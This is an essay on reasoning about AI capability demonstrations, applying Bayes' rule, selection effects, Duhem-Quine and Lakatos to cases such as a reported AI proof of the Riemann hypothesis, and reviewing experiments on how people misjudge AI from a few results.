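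He also recalled being asked at dinner the evening before how many more years AI would need to prove the hypothesis, and warning against being sure it would take years. This is a weak form of prediction, and we have only his word for it, but he gave as his reason that AI had already proved that no zero lies further than 3/8 from the line. He said that result carried most of the consequences for number theory. Aaronson agrees with De Toffoli and Duede that mathematicians will not be satisfied until they can reconstruct the ideas themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. He doesn't treat that as a reason to discount what the AI did.

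The British mathematician Kit Yates said what a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean before he knew whether the announced one would be verified, and he kept to that view afterwards. On 20 November, in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026), he called the announcement "Huge news, if true" and wrote that a proof which survived scrutiny would have enormous consequences for how we understand what AI can do. A week later, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that we would look back on the proof as the moment we realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours, and compared it to AlphaGo's 37th move.

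His claim that AI has overtaken humans goes a little beyond the evidence, since one gifted human and Claude found the proof together. Marcus's point about collaboration is useful here, even to someone who does not share his scepticism. Yates does say, though, that the proof is unlikely to change many people's lives.

| | This result | What the AI can do | The larger view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus | Accepts it | Doubts that AI could have done it alone | Rejects the idea that general AI has arrived, and doubts that the method will transfer |
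| Yudkowsky | Accepts it | Expects AI to excel at anything people can test | Accepts that an extinction-level threat may be near |
| De Toffoli and Duede | Deny that it is a proof in the full sense | Deny that it has given mathematicians insight | Reject the idea that AI threatens mathematics |
| Association for Human Mathematics | Withheld full confidence on the first day | Accepts that AI can investigate deep questions | Accepts that AI companies threaten society |
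| Aaronson | Bet on it before certification | Expects more such results soon | Accepts that little can be taken for granted now |
| Yates | Accepted it once Lean's developers had certified it | Believes AI has overtaken humans in mathematics | Expects mathematicians' work to change |

Some people did reject the event claim outright. *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (Singal, 2026) describes a supposed debunking of the proof and the many people who spread it. This denial is easier to answer than doubt about what an exam score means, because the code and Rubinstein's scripts are public, and doubters can check the proof without trusting Anthropic, OpenAI or any panel of graders. Rubinstein's final check of the shortened proof took five hours.

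## When is it reasonable to see a demonstration and keep your opinion?

Marcus accepted the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis and still doubted that general AI had arrived. People who react this way may be avoiding the evidence, or they may have weighed it correctly and found that it justified only a small change in their view. Bayes' rule helps to distinguish the two because it shows how much a person's own probability estimates require them to change their mind.

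### A win worth seven points

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that machines are close to reasoning in general. A company announces a match between its program and a human champion. She gives the program a 90% chance of winning if machines are close to general reasoning and a 60% chance if they aren't, because engineers can often build a program that wins a particular contest without general reasoning.

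Of 1,000 possible worlds that she can't yet tell apart, the claim is true in 200. The program wins in 180 of those and in 480 of the 800 where the claim is false. If the program wins, she is in one of 660 worlds, and the claim is true in 180 of them, or about 27%. If it loses, she is in one of the other 340, and the claim is true in only 20 of them, or about 6%.

So a win should raise her belief by seven points, and a loss should lower it by fourteen. She expects a win 66% of the time and a loss 34% of the time, so the weighted average of her two possible beliefs is 0.66 × 27.3% + 0.34 × 5.9% = 20%, which is where she started. The average must equal her starting belief because the match only sorts the 200 worlds in which the claim is true into two groups, without changing their total.

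Eliezer Yudkowsky's LessWrong post *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gave a name to the rule that the average of the possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior. Mathematicians know it as the law of total expectation. The post explains that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must therefore balance a low chance of strong evidence in the other, so the result people expect should move them least. An observer who thought the machine would probably win, and then watched it win, may keep her opinion because she learned little from the result, even if this looks stubborn.

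Yudkowsky illustrates how people break the rule with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. Prosecutors took an evil life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. A milder version of this mistake is common in arguments about AI. Suppose the observer would drop to 6% if the AI lost but stay at 20% if it won, on the grounds that the game turned out not to need intelligence. Her expected belief after the match is about 15%, so she expects the match to make her more sceptical. If she thinks this, she should already be below 20%.

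Someone whose opinion would be the same after every outcome, like the second chess observer described earlier, avoids this inconsistency, but only if he thought the match uninformative before it was played. He can't tell his friends in April that the match will settle the question and in May that it was never relevant, unless he learned something in between, such as how the program chose its moves.

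The rule also applies to people who expect to be convinced later. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* states that your present belief must match your best estimate of your later belief. Suppose someone says that a certain feat would raise her belief to 80%, and she is 95% sure that a machine will perform it within a year. She should already be at 76% or higher (0.95 × 0.80), rather than staying at 20% until she sees it happen.

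### What the demonstrator chooses

A win could be as likely as 60% even if the broad claim is false, largely because the demonstrator usually picks the task, the date and what to publish. A company can rehearse in private, choose a contest that suits its system, and book the hall only when the rehearsals go well. This makes a public success likely whether or not the claim is true. If the observer thinks careful staging raises the chance of a win to 98% if the claim is true and 90% if it is false, a win should raise her confidence in the claim only from 20% to 21%.

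Public events differ in how much risk the demonstrator takes. Libratus played a number of hands that was fixed in advance, and the betting odds were against it, so its win was strong evidence, at least about poker. IBM retired Deep Blue after its win, so Deep Blue could never lose a later match.

Choosing what to publish can mislead even more than choosing the task. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* gives the example of a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* shows that this same report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the flips were chosen. If the reporter had decided beforehand to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads, and the probability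 rises from 50% to 89%. If he reports every head and never mentions tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the probability falls to 6%.

The same arithmetic applies to a company that tries its AI on many open problems. Say that a strong system solves each problem with a 10% chance and a weak one with a 2% chance. Success on one problem that outsiders chose in advance has a likelihood ratio of 5 in favour of the strong system. But if the company tries 100 problems and we hear only that it solved at least one, the ratio is about 1.15, because even the weak system would manage that 87% of the time. If the company publishes the whole count, the evidence becomes far stronger than any single success. Ten solutions out of 100 would favour the strong system by about 4,600 to 1, and two out of 100 would favour the weak one by about 170 to 1. (This assumes that the problems are equally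 hard and the attempts independent.)

In January, when people were celebrating AI solutions to the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Tao (2026) wrote that people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to say so, and that failures seldom spread on social media. He recommended a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded failures as well as successes. It put the true success rate at about one or two percent. With more than 600 problems open, that still meant a substantial number of solutions, though mostly to the easier ones.

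Tao still credited the successes. He called one of them "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports that he also warned against reading too much into a problem's age. A fifty-year-old problem may have defeated many experts, or nobody may have seriously tried it. In April he was still describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures", in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

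After earlier scattered successes, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once on 6 October. The next day, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the company had not described its procedure or its failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a real step towards general AI or a clever use of proof-checking software with no generality, and that "from the initial report, we can tell almost nothing." In Bayesian terms, he was giving the release a likelihood ratio close to 1.

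Three days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model. The model made progress on 372 of them (about 9%) and fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the total. These were not the same problems as in Tao's database, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but solving 6% of a list of major open problems is hard to attribute to lucky selection. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reported that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems in November.

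Marcus's complaint about the failure rate was fair when he made it, but repeating it unchanged after 10 October would not have been.

The objection that evidence was selected is easy to overuse, because someone selects nearly all the evidence we see. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* warns against using it to dismiss any evidence one dislikes. A listener who knows how the reporter chose what to report can correct for that choice, and the remaining evidence may still be strong.

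### Which belief should give way?

Selection makes a win less surprising, but even an observer who is surprised may keep her larger view by giving up another belief that, together with that view, led her to expect a loss. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that scientists always test a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions. When a prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the point to all our beliefs about the world.

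*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) describes two attempts to rescue Newton's theory of gravity by proposing another planet. When Uranus did not move as the theory implied, Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were no more planets, and calculated where another one would have to be. Observers found Neptune there a year later. Le Verrier then proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He died convinced that Vulcan existed, but it did not, and Einstein's theory later explained the orbit without it.

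Gershman takes from the philosopher Michael Strevens a formula for how much confidence a central belief should lose when it and an auxiliary assumption together make a false prediction. Let h be the central belief and a the assumption. After the prediction fails:

new P(h) = P(h) × (1 − P(a|h)) / (1 − P(a|h) × P(h))

P(a|h) is the person's confidence in the assumption, given the central belief. The formula simplifies by treating the result as impossible if both beliefs are true and as certain otherwise.

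For a sceptic watching a match, the central belief is "machines are far from general reasoning", and the assumption is "only a machine close to general reasoning could win this". If both are true, the machine must lose. The table shows how her beliefs should change if it wins, assuming she treated the two as independent beforehand.

| "Far from general reasoning", before | "Only a general reasoner could win", before | "Far from general reasoning", after | "Only a general reasoner could win", after |
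|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 76% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 67% | 17% |
| 80% | 90% | 29% | 64% |
| 99% | 90% | 91% | 8% |

The person in the second row loses 13 points of confidence in her main view and 33 in the assumption. She reasonably concludes that the game probably didn't require general reasoning. The person in the third row was surer that the game was a good test than that machines were far off, so he should change his mind about the machines. Hofstadter, who gave up the idea that chess requires thought but still believed that machines lack it, may have been in the position of the person in the last row.

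Gershman stresses that a strong prior can protect a belief without any wishful thinking. A belief that is rational to keep can still be false, as Vulcan shows. And in every row the main belief becomes somewhat less probable, so the formula doesn't justify someone in saying that the win made no difference to her main view, unless she had no confidence in the test to begin with.

### Two honest observers who move apart

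*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) proves that two people can reason perfectly from the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions. In its example, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is ahead. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that he is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is better.

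If two people agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, they must move in the same direction, however different their priors. They can move in opposite directions only if some factor, such as who is playing white in a chess game, affects the evidence other than through the claim, and they hold different beliefs about that factor.

Kasparov's hint in 1997 that a human had secretly picked some of Deep Blue's moves suggests an AI example. Nora and Tom both give a 20% probability to the claim that machines are close to general reasoning. They watch a machine win a match with several quiet, human-looking moves, and they agree on these estimates:

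| | The company is honest | The company would cheat if necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a win if the claim is true | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of such a win if the claim is false | 20% | 90% |

A strong machine plays well without help, so the upper row is the same for honest and dishonest companies. A weak machine seldom plays like this by itself, but a dishonest company can slip in a grandmaster's moves whenever the machine gets into trouble.

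Nora thinks there is a 5% chance that the company would cheat, so she puts the chance of such a win, if the claim is false, at 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 90% = 23.5%. Her likelihood ratio is about 2.6, and her belief in the claim rises from 20% to 39%. Tom thinks there is an 80% chance that the company would cheat, so he puts the chance of such a win at 76% if the claim is false. His ratio is 0.79, and his belief in the claim falls from 20% to 16%. His belief that the company would cheat rises from 80% to 92%. A second win of the same kind would raise Nora's belief in the claim to 53% and lower Tom's to 12%.

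Tom's beliefs must still satisfy conservation of expected evidence. Since this win lowers his belief in the claim, not seeing such a win would have had to raise it to about 29%. If he would have treated a defeat as further proof that machines are nowhere near general reasoning, he is reasoning like Spee's prosecutors. Showing Tom the machine's logs would also be more useful than staging another match, because he and Nora disagree about the company. Gershman similarly concludes that persuading people often requires changing the assumptions they use to interpret the evidence.

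Jern and colleagues also tested whether real people reason like this. They asked 417 people online to diagnose an imaginary patient, showed them how common each disease was, and then gave them two contradictory test results. In one condition, a perfect reasoner would become more certain of the first diagnosis, given the background figures. When the researchers first asked which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% of people in this condition became more certain, compared with 22% in a control condition. Without that question, the most common response was to become less certain, although the correct response was still more common than in the control condition. So background beliefs pushed people in the right direction, but many did not reason correctly, even about a simple case with the numbers in front of them.

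Researchers disagree about how far this excuses stubbornness. Mandelbaum argues that people don't update their beliefs in a Bayesian way, and that belief change works more like an immune system that protects the self. Kevin Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* that people can rationally become polarised even when they can predict it, but he concedes that this means rejecting the standard Bayesian assumptions. Under those assumptions, Jern and colleagues' result applies to a person whom the evidence happens to push the wrong way, but not to one who can predict that next year's demonstrations will leave him more sceptical than he is now.

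### Small changes add up

After a single match, an observer who moves from 20% to 27% is hard to distinguish from one who doesn't move, but after ten wins they should be far apart. Ten independent wins, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The first observer's odds go from 1:4 to more than 14:1, a probability of about 94%, and she passes 50% at the fourth win. Someone who decides each time that a ratio of 1.5 is too small to bother with, and goes back to 20%, makes ten small mistakes and is still at 20% when his own estimates imply about 94%.

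The calculation must also include losses. On the observer's estimates, a loss has a ratio of 0.25, so it cancels more than three wins. Ten wins and two losses would leave her at 47%, and ten wins and three losses at 18%, slightly below where she began. If companies announced the ten wins but not the three losses, someone who counted only the reported results would be at 94%. The possibility of unreported failures is a much better reason for caution than doubts about the individual wins. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her* adds that reading several sources does not help when they all leave out the same kind of result. That tends to happen when, as Tao describes, nobody has much reason to report a failure.

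Multiplying the ratios also requires the wins to be independent, meaning that if the broad claim is false, one win doesn't make the next more likely. The wins wouldn't be independent if they had a shared explanation. Suppose that if the claim is false, there is a 20% chance that engineers have found a method that wins every contest of this kind without general reasoning, and an 80% chance that they haven't, in which case the chance of winning each contest is 50%. The chance of any one win is still 60%, but the chance of ten wins in a row is now about 20% instead of 0.6%. If the claim is true, the chance of ten wins is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The ratio for the whole run is therefore about 1.7 instead of 58, and the observer should end up about 30% confident in the claim.

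A modest suspicion that one trick explains everything can thus remove most of a long record's weight as evidence, so it matters what the wins have in common. On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model called Astra had made ten mathematical advances, as Quanta Magazine (2026) reported. Many mathematicians spoke of a phase transition in what AI could do in mathematics, and for that claim the ten results and the hundreds that followed in October are overwhelming evidence. For the claim that machines are close to reasoning in general, they count for much less than ten separate wins, because they came from one model, one company and one subject, in which software can check the answers, and Marcus's explanation covers them all.

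The details of a large release can still rule out some shared explanations. Leech and colleagues report that only 78 of the 372 October results were counterexamples, which an AI might find by trying many cases, and that the results came from most broad areas of mathematics. They also estimate that each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which makes it hard to attribute the results to thousands of AI agents working together. Anyone who relied on these explanations should have revised their opinion.

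Wins in unrelated fields are the hardest to explain away together, but how much they show depends on whether general or specialised systems achieved them. Separate teams built Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Libratus, each for one kind of game, so their record mostly shows that engineers can master one game after another. General language models have passed a bar exam, imitated politicians convincingly and written olympiad proofs, and no one has to build a new system for each task. A sceptic can have a good explanation for each of these results, but if he has five unrelated explanations and is 80% sure of each, he should be only about 33% sure that all five are right.

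### Telling correction from evasion

A person may reasonably answer a demonstration by changing an assumption, but she could do this forever. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge such changes over time. He observed that scientists protect the central ideas of a research programme by adjusting the assumptions around them, and he thought they were often right to. In Lakatos (1970), *Science as Successful Prediction*, a series of theories is "progressive" if each new version predicts some new and unexpected fact and some of these predictions turn out to be true, and "degenerating" otherwise.

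Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to correctly predict when a comet would return, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* recounts. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. Its followers predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially advanced society, and when it happened in Russia, they found an explanation afterwards. Astronomers also made bold predictions of two planets nobody had seen, Neptune and Vulcan, but found only Neptune.

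This fits the Bayesian account. Later results can support an explanation of the last result only if it rules out some of what could happen next, because otherwise no result could show that it was wrong.

Lakatos was especially contemptuous of rescuing a theory by changing the meaning of its words. Saying after a match that the winner was not "really" thinking, without explaining further, is a rescue of this kind. Saying that Deep Blue won by searching through huge numbers of positions is better, because it implies that the same approach should struggle at a game with far more possible moves. That prediction could have failed, but it held for Go, where it took another nineteen years and a program that had learned from human play to beat Lee Sedol.

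*Summits and Goalposts* applies Lakatos's distinction to Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The organisers have replaced the test twice as machines caught up, each time with a specific prediction of what systems at the time still could not do. Those predictions distinguish the replacements from moving the goalposts. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests whether a system can explore an unfamiliar environment and work out its goal. The best models at first scored below 1%, so the prediction was right.

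The first version of the test lasted about five years, and the second about one. In November 2026, when the third version was eight months old, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a set-up adapted to the company's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests. Each version found a real weakness, so the series was progressive in Lakatos's sense. But anyone who uses the tests to argue that general AI is far away also has to explain why each weakness has disappeared faster than the last.

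Lakatos set no deadline for this kind of explanation. If the Earth moves, the nearest stars should seem to shift slightly over the year, but astronomers couldn't detect this until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus. They kept his theory in the meantime. Because a degenerating programme can recover, Lakatos's test can show that a sceptic or an enthusiast is doing badly at the moment, but it can't prove that either should give up.

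## What mistakes do people make when they judge AI from a few results?

To apply Bayes' rule to a result, an observer needs its likelihood ratio, and she has to guess it for a machine she has hardly used. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have tested how people make these guesses, usually by showing volunteers a few of an AI system's answers and asking what it will get right next. None of the experiments used a public match, exam or proof. The Seoul students did follow a real match, but Bae and colleagues were not looking for errors of reasoning. Researchers have therefore observed these mistakes only in online experiments, one of which used a working chatbot, and we can only infer that audiences also made them about Deep Blue or the bar exam.

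### Judging machines by what people find hard

Someone who can solve a hard geometry problem can nearly always do long division, so a teacher learns a lot about a pupil from a few answers. Suppose a strong pupil and a weak one have these chances:

| Result | Strong pupil | Weak pupil | Likelihood ratio for "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves an easy problem | 98% | 80% | 1.2 |
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 15% | 4 |
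| Misses an easy problem | 2% | 20% | 0.1 |
| Misses a hard problem | 40% | 85% | 0.5 |

If a pupil solves a hard problem, that is good evidence that she is strong, and if she misses an easy one, that is very good evidence that she is weak. Solving an easy problem or missing a hard one tells us much less. *Human projection* means assuming that what is hard or easy for people is also hard or easy for an AI system. Someone who projects interprets a machine's answers as if they came from a pupil.

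Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, looked for this habit using 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each problem was for people by the share of adults who got it wrong, then gave the problems to ChatGPT (version 3.5, as of August 2023). It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the adults, and missed about one in five problems whether people found them easy or hard. So for this system, missing an easy problem was no worse a sign of overall ability than missing a hard one.

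The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate guesses about how likely ChatGPT was to have solved particular problems. The guesses averaged 80%, which was almost right, but they ranged from about 90% for the easiest problems to about 65% for the hardest, when they should have been the same throughout. Another 222 people made guesses about a randomly chosen person, and their guesses fell about twice as steeply with difficulty. People therefore expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than it would a person, but they still overestimated its effect.

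Each participant also estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving another hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and estimated again. The researchers estimated by regression that seeing ChatGPT solve a problem that about 87% of people miss raised participants' estimates roughly 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% miss. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their estimates about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one.

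The participants' mistake is understandable, because they had no way of knowing how ChatGPT's errors were distributed. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people who can't predict a machine fall back on what they know about other people. The system they tested is long out of date, and newer ones may not have the same flat record on school mathematics, so the experiment is better evidence about people's habits than about how AI fails.

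If audiences also project human patterns of ability onto AI, they will read too much into both its successes and its mistakes. Chollet's argument against chess as a test of intelligence is an argument against projection, since a program may not need the general ability that a person needs to become a champion. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business-school exam but also miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Projection could lead an enthusiast to overestimate ChatGPT because of the exam and a sceptic to underestimate it because of the miscount.

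### Why projection leads to all-or-nothing judgements

People who use a system for longer see more of its results, which ought to correct their first impressions. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why it may not. In their model, the difficulty that a person expects a problem to have for the AI is

expected difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for the AI

where λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly she projects. If λ is 1, she thinks that AI and people find the same problems hard, so the only thing left to learn is which of them is abler. Whichever is abler must then be better at everything.

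Suppose people solve 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solves 66% of both. A manager should give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to people, but she can't settle on this if she assumes that problems hard for people are just as hard for AI. If she tries the AI on hard problems, she sees it beat people by 66% to 23%, concludes that it is more able, and gives it the easy problems as well. If she tries it on easy problems, she sees it lose by 66% to 78%, concludes that it is less able, and stops using it. She then sees no more results that could correct her. The same is true of someone who dismisses AI after one bad experience and never tries it again.

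The researchers used these success rates in an experiment with 117 people. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a person or an AI and saw whether each answer was right. Then they chose who would handle ten more problems of each kind. Half of them worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo whose answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other half worked with a "black box", which the instructions described without human references. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% in the black box group.

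The evidence that a plainer presentation leads to better choices comes only from the 117 people, who were a second sample. In a first sample of 309, the black box also reduced the number who gave everything to the AI, but it did not increase the number who chose best. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that many participants had misjudged which problems people find hard, so they told the second group that one set was at grade-school level and the other at high-school level.

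The experiment was built to detect people giving every problem to the AI, but that mistake would lower their scores only slightly. Out of 20 final problems, it would produce 13.2 correct answers on average, compared with 14.4 for the best choice. Refusing to use the AI at all would produce only 10.1.

### Errors that no person would make

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey summarised parenting books and articles as a set of questions and answers, which the site's staff checked. When a parent asks a question, Dewey finds the closest one in the set and shows its answer. The answers are therefore good, but sometimes they are for a different question from the one the parent asked.

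Some of these mix-ups look more human than others. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is useless but understandable. An answer about the best baby food is just as useless, and no person would give it. The researchers found five pairs of conversations, among about 2,200 real ones, in which parents had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, one much more understandable than the other.

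They then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three good answers followed by two useless ones. Half of the participants saw understandable errors and half saw strange ones. Both groups lowered their estimates of how often Dewey was right, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the strange errors. Participants could then choose between a link to the chatbot and a link to a library of parenting articles. Among those who had seen understandable errors, 49% chose the chatbot link, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the difference in link choice is the more reliable result.

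Parents who saw Dewey's strange errors judged it too harshly if they thought those errors made it less accurate, since most of its answers are very useful. Strange errors may even be safer than plausible ones. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food will notice at once, but she might act on a plausible answer to the wrong question.

Not every experiment has found that errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on AI more than errors on hard ones. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) registered that prediction before collecting data for *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams from written instructions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then wrote instructions for new diagrams and bid for the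 chance to have the tool draw them, earning 50 cents for each success. The researchers set the price at random after each bid, so participants had no reason to bid more or less than they thought the chance was worth.

People bid less when they had seen more errors, an average of 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Average bids were similar whether the errors were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and chance could easily produce that difference. Before the experiment, the researchers had decided that a difference of 5 cents would be large enough to matter. The results make a difference that large unlikely, so the difficulty of the diagrams probably had little or no effect.

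The two sets of results may be compatible. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw one answer before revising their estimate, while Anthis and colleagues' saw ten, with all the errors at one end of the difficulty scale. A pattern that clear is easy to learn, even if it is the reverse of what people expect. Someone who noticed it might bid less for simple diagrams and more for complex ones, leaving their average bid unchanged. A questionnaire in the same study found that people's general expectations of AI did fall more after easy errors than after hard ones, so some of them may have projected without letting it affect their bids. In an unplanned analysis, people who rarely read about AI bid much less after seeing five easy errors than after five hard ones. If that holds up, projection should be strongest among newcomers, who make up much of the audience for a public demonstration.

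### Moving too little, or not moving

Participants in the diagram experiment changed their bids less than the demonstration seemed to justify. If the tool worked as often for them as it had in the demonstration, a chance to use it was worth 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a difference of 20 cents. Their bids fell by only 6 cents. They may have doubted their own instructions or disliked gambling, but a more direct test also found that people react too little to the results they see.

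*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 Americans worked with an AI assistant on three tasks: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. Each participant did ten rounds of each task, for a total of 7,200 rounds. The assistant was a script that the researchers wrote to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. After each round, participants saw whether the assistant had been right and estimated its chance of being right next time.

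The researchers worked out how much people should have changed their estimates by asking them before each task what they would believe after one correct answer and after one incorrect answer. They used these replies to infer how firmly each person held her opinion, which they expressed as a number of imaginary earlier rounds. Suppose she starts at 70% and her replies match those of someone who has already seen ten rounds, seven of them correct. After one failure, her estimate should be 7 out of 11, or about 64%. People typically changed their estimates by about half as much as this calculation required, so hers would fall to 67%.

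If the assistant gets three of ten grammar rounds right, her estimate should end at 10 out of 20, or 50%. If she updates at half speed, it would end at about 60%, although the assistant's true rate is 30%. Most of that error comes from her firm starting opinion, and slow updating adds the rest. People's first estimates also rose with their general trust in automation, by about 8 percentage points for each extra point on a five-point trust scale.

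On average, participants moved their estimates 49% as far as the Bayesian calculation required. That could mean that everybody moves about half as far as they should, or that people often do not move at all. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data to separate the two. Participants gave exactly the same estimate as before in 67% of rounds. When they did change their estimate, they moved it about 95% as far as the calculation required.

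The 95% figure is inflated because it counts only the rounds in which people moved, so it doesn't show that people reason almost perfectly once they start. Biswas and colleagues also point out that people may change their minds without moving the slider, because they round their estimates, get bored or don't think a small change worth reporting. Rounding alone should not slow the average much, though. Someone whose belief slips from 70% to 67%, 64% and 61%, and who reports to the nearest ten, will report 70, 70, 60 and 60. Two of her three steps disappear, but the other looks too big and roughly makes up for them. A real reluctance to change, or to move the slider, better explains the missing half.

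Some participants never changed their estimates of the assistant's accuracy during the 30 rounds. They saw results as surprising as everyone else's, but by the end of a task their estimates were off by about 30 points on average, compared with 21 for the rest.

The further a result was from what participants expected, the more likely they were to change their estimates. This could matter for a long run of demonstrations, although nobody has tested this. An audience that reacts only to big surprises would ignore a series of mildly surprising wins, even if together they should have changed its opinion a great deal.

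Projection makes people read too much into results and slow updating makes them read too little, but both findings can be true because the experiments measure different things. A person can give a hard success too much weight compared with an easy one and still change their beliefs too little after both.

### What people infer about other tasks

A capability demonstration can change people's broader views of AI only if they generalize from one task to others. Biswas and colleagues' first study found that people do this even between unrelated tasks. When a participant's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers consider this a mistake because a rational user would start afresh with each task, but that standard seems too strict. The participants thought they were dealing with a single assistant, and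 one that does well at one task is slightly more likely to be well made in general. The carry-over misled them in this experiment because the researchers had set the assistant's accuracy separately for each task.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that seeing a single answer had much less effect on how people expected a model to do on another question. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, ranging from law to logical puzzles. For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers had to train a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's estimates, and used it to collect most of their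 18,972 examples.

People did draw conclusions from one question to another when the two seemed related. The program predicted that a wrong answer in chemistry would probably change their estimate for a question about metabolism, but that a right answer about a television comedy would not change their estimate for arithmetic. The predicted chance that someone would change her estimate was also higher after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

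Dreyfuss and Raux think their model explains why a result on one question changes people's beliefs about so few others. People treat mathematics and physics as nearly the same ability, and mathematics and literature as different ones, so a result affects their beliefs only within what they regard as one field. If that is right, projection makes people too sure that an AI that solves hard equations can do sums, but barely changes their beliefs about whether it can write a novel. A chess fan who admits that a computer plays better than any human but sees no reason to think it can hold a conversation is reasoning the same way, and would have been right about Deep Blue.

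Judging AI from a few results fails when a system's abilities do not group together as a person's do. Vafa and colleagues describe a model that correctly tracked which positions players had swapped in a football match, then got an almost identical question wrong. Seeing the correct answer had made people more confident that the model would get the other question right. The researchers warn that larger models can create false confidence in this way, but the evidence is thin. They scored eight models from 0 to 1 on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. For a cautious user, who relies on a model only when she is 99% sure of it, GPT-4 scored lowest, but only slightly, at 0.379 against 0.392 for the best. For a user who needs to be only 50% sure, GPT-4 scored highest by a clear margin. The expectations were also a program's estimates of what people would think, and all the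 models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Does news about AI move the goalposts?

None of these experiments tested whether people change their standards when a machine succeeds. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin came closer in five studies with 5,111 people, published in 2023. They had noticed that when AlphaGo was winning, people tended to start talking about what AI still could not do.

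*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment. The researchers listed ten human attributes that people also see in AI, such as using language, using logic and remembering things, and ten that people see as distinctively human, such as humour, morality and love. About 800 people then read an article about either the "artificial intelligence revolution" or the remarkable attributes of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees. In another experiment, telling people that AI was improving was enough to produce the same effect. The researchers named this the "AI Effect", which could be confused with the older use of the term.

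Readers were randomly assigned to an article, so the article must have caused the difference. Santoro and Monin had also predicted that readers would downgrade the attributes that people share with AI, but readers considered language and logic as essential as before. Someone who moves the goalposts would be expected to say that logic never mattered much, now that machines have it, and these readers did not.

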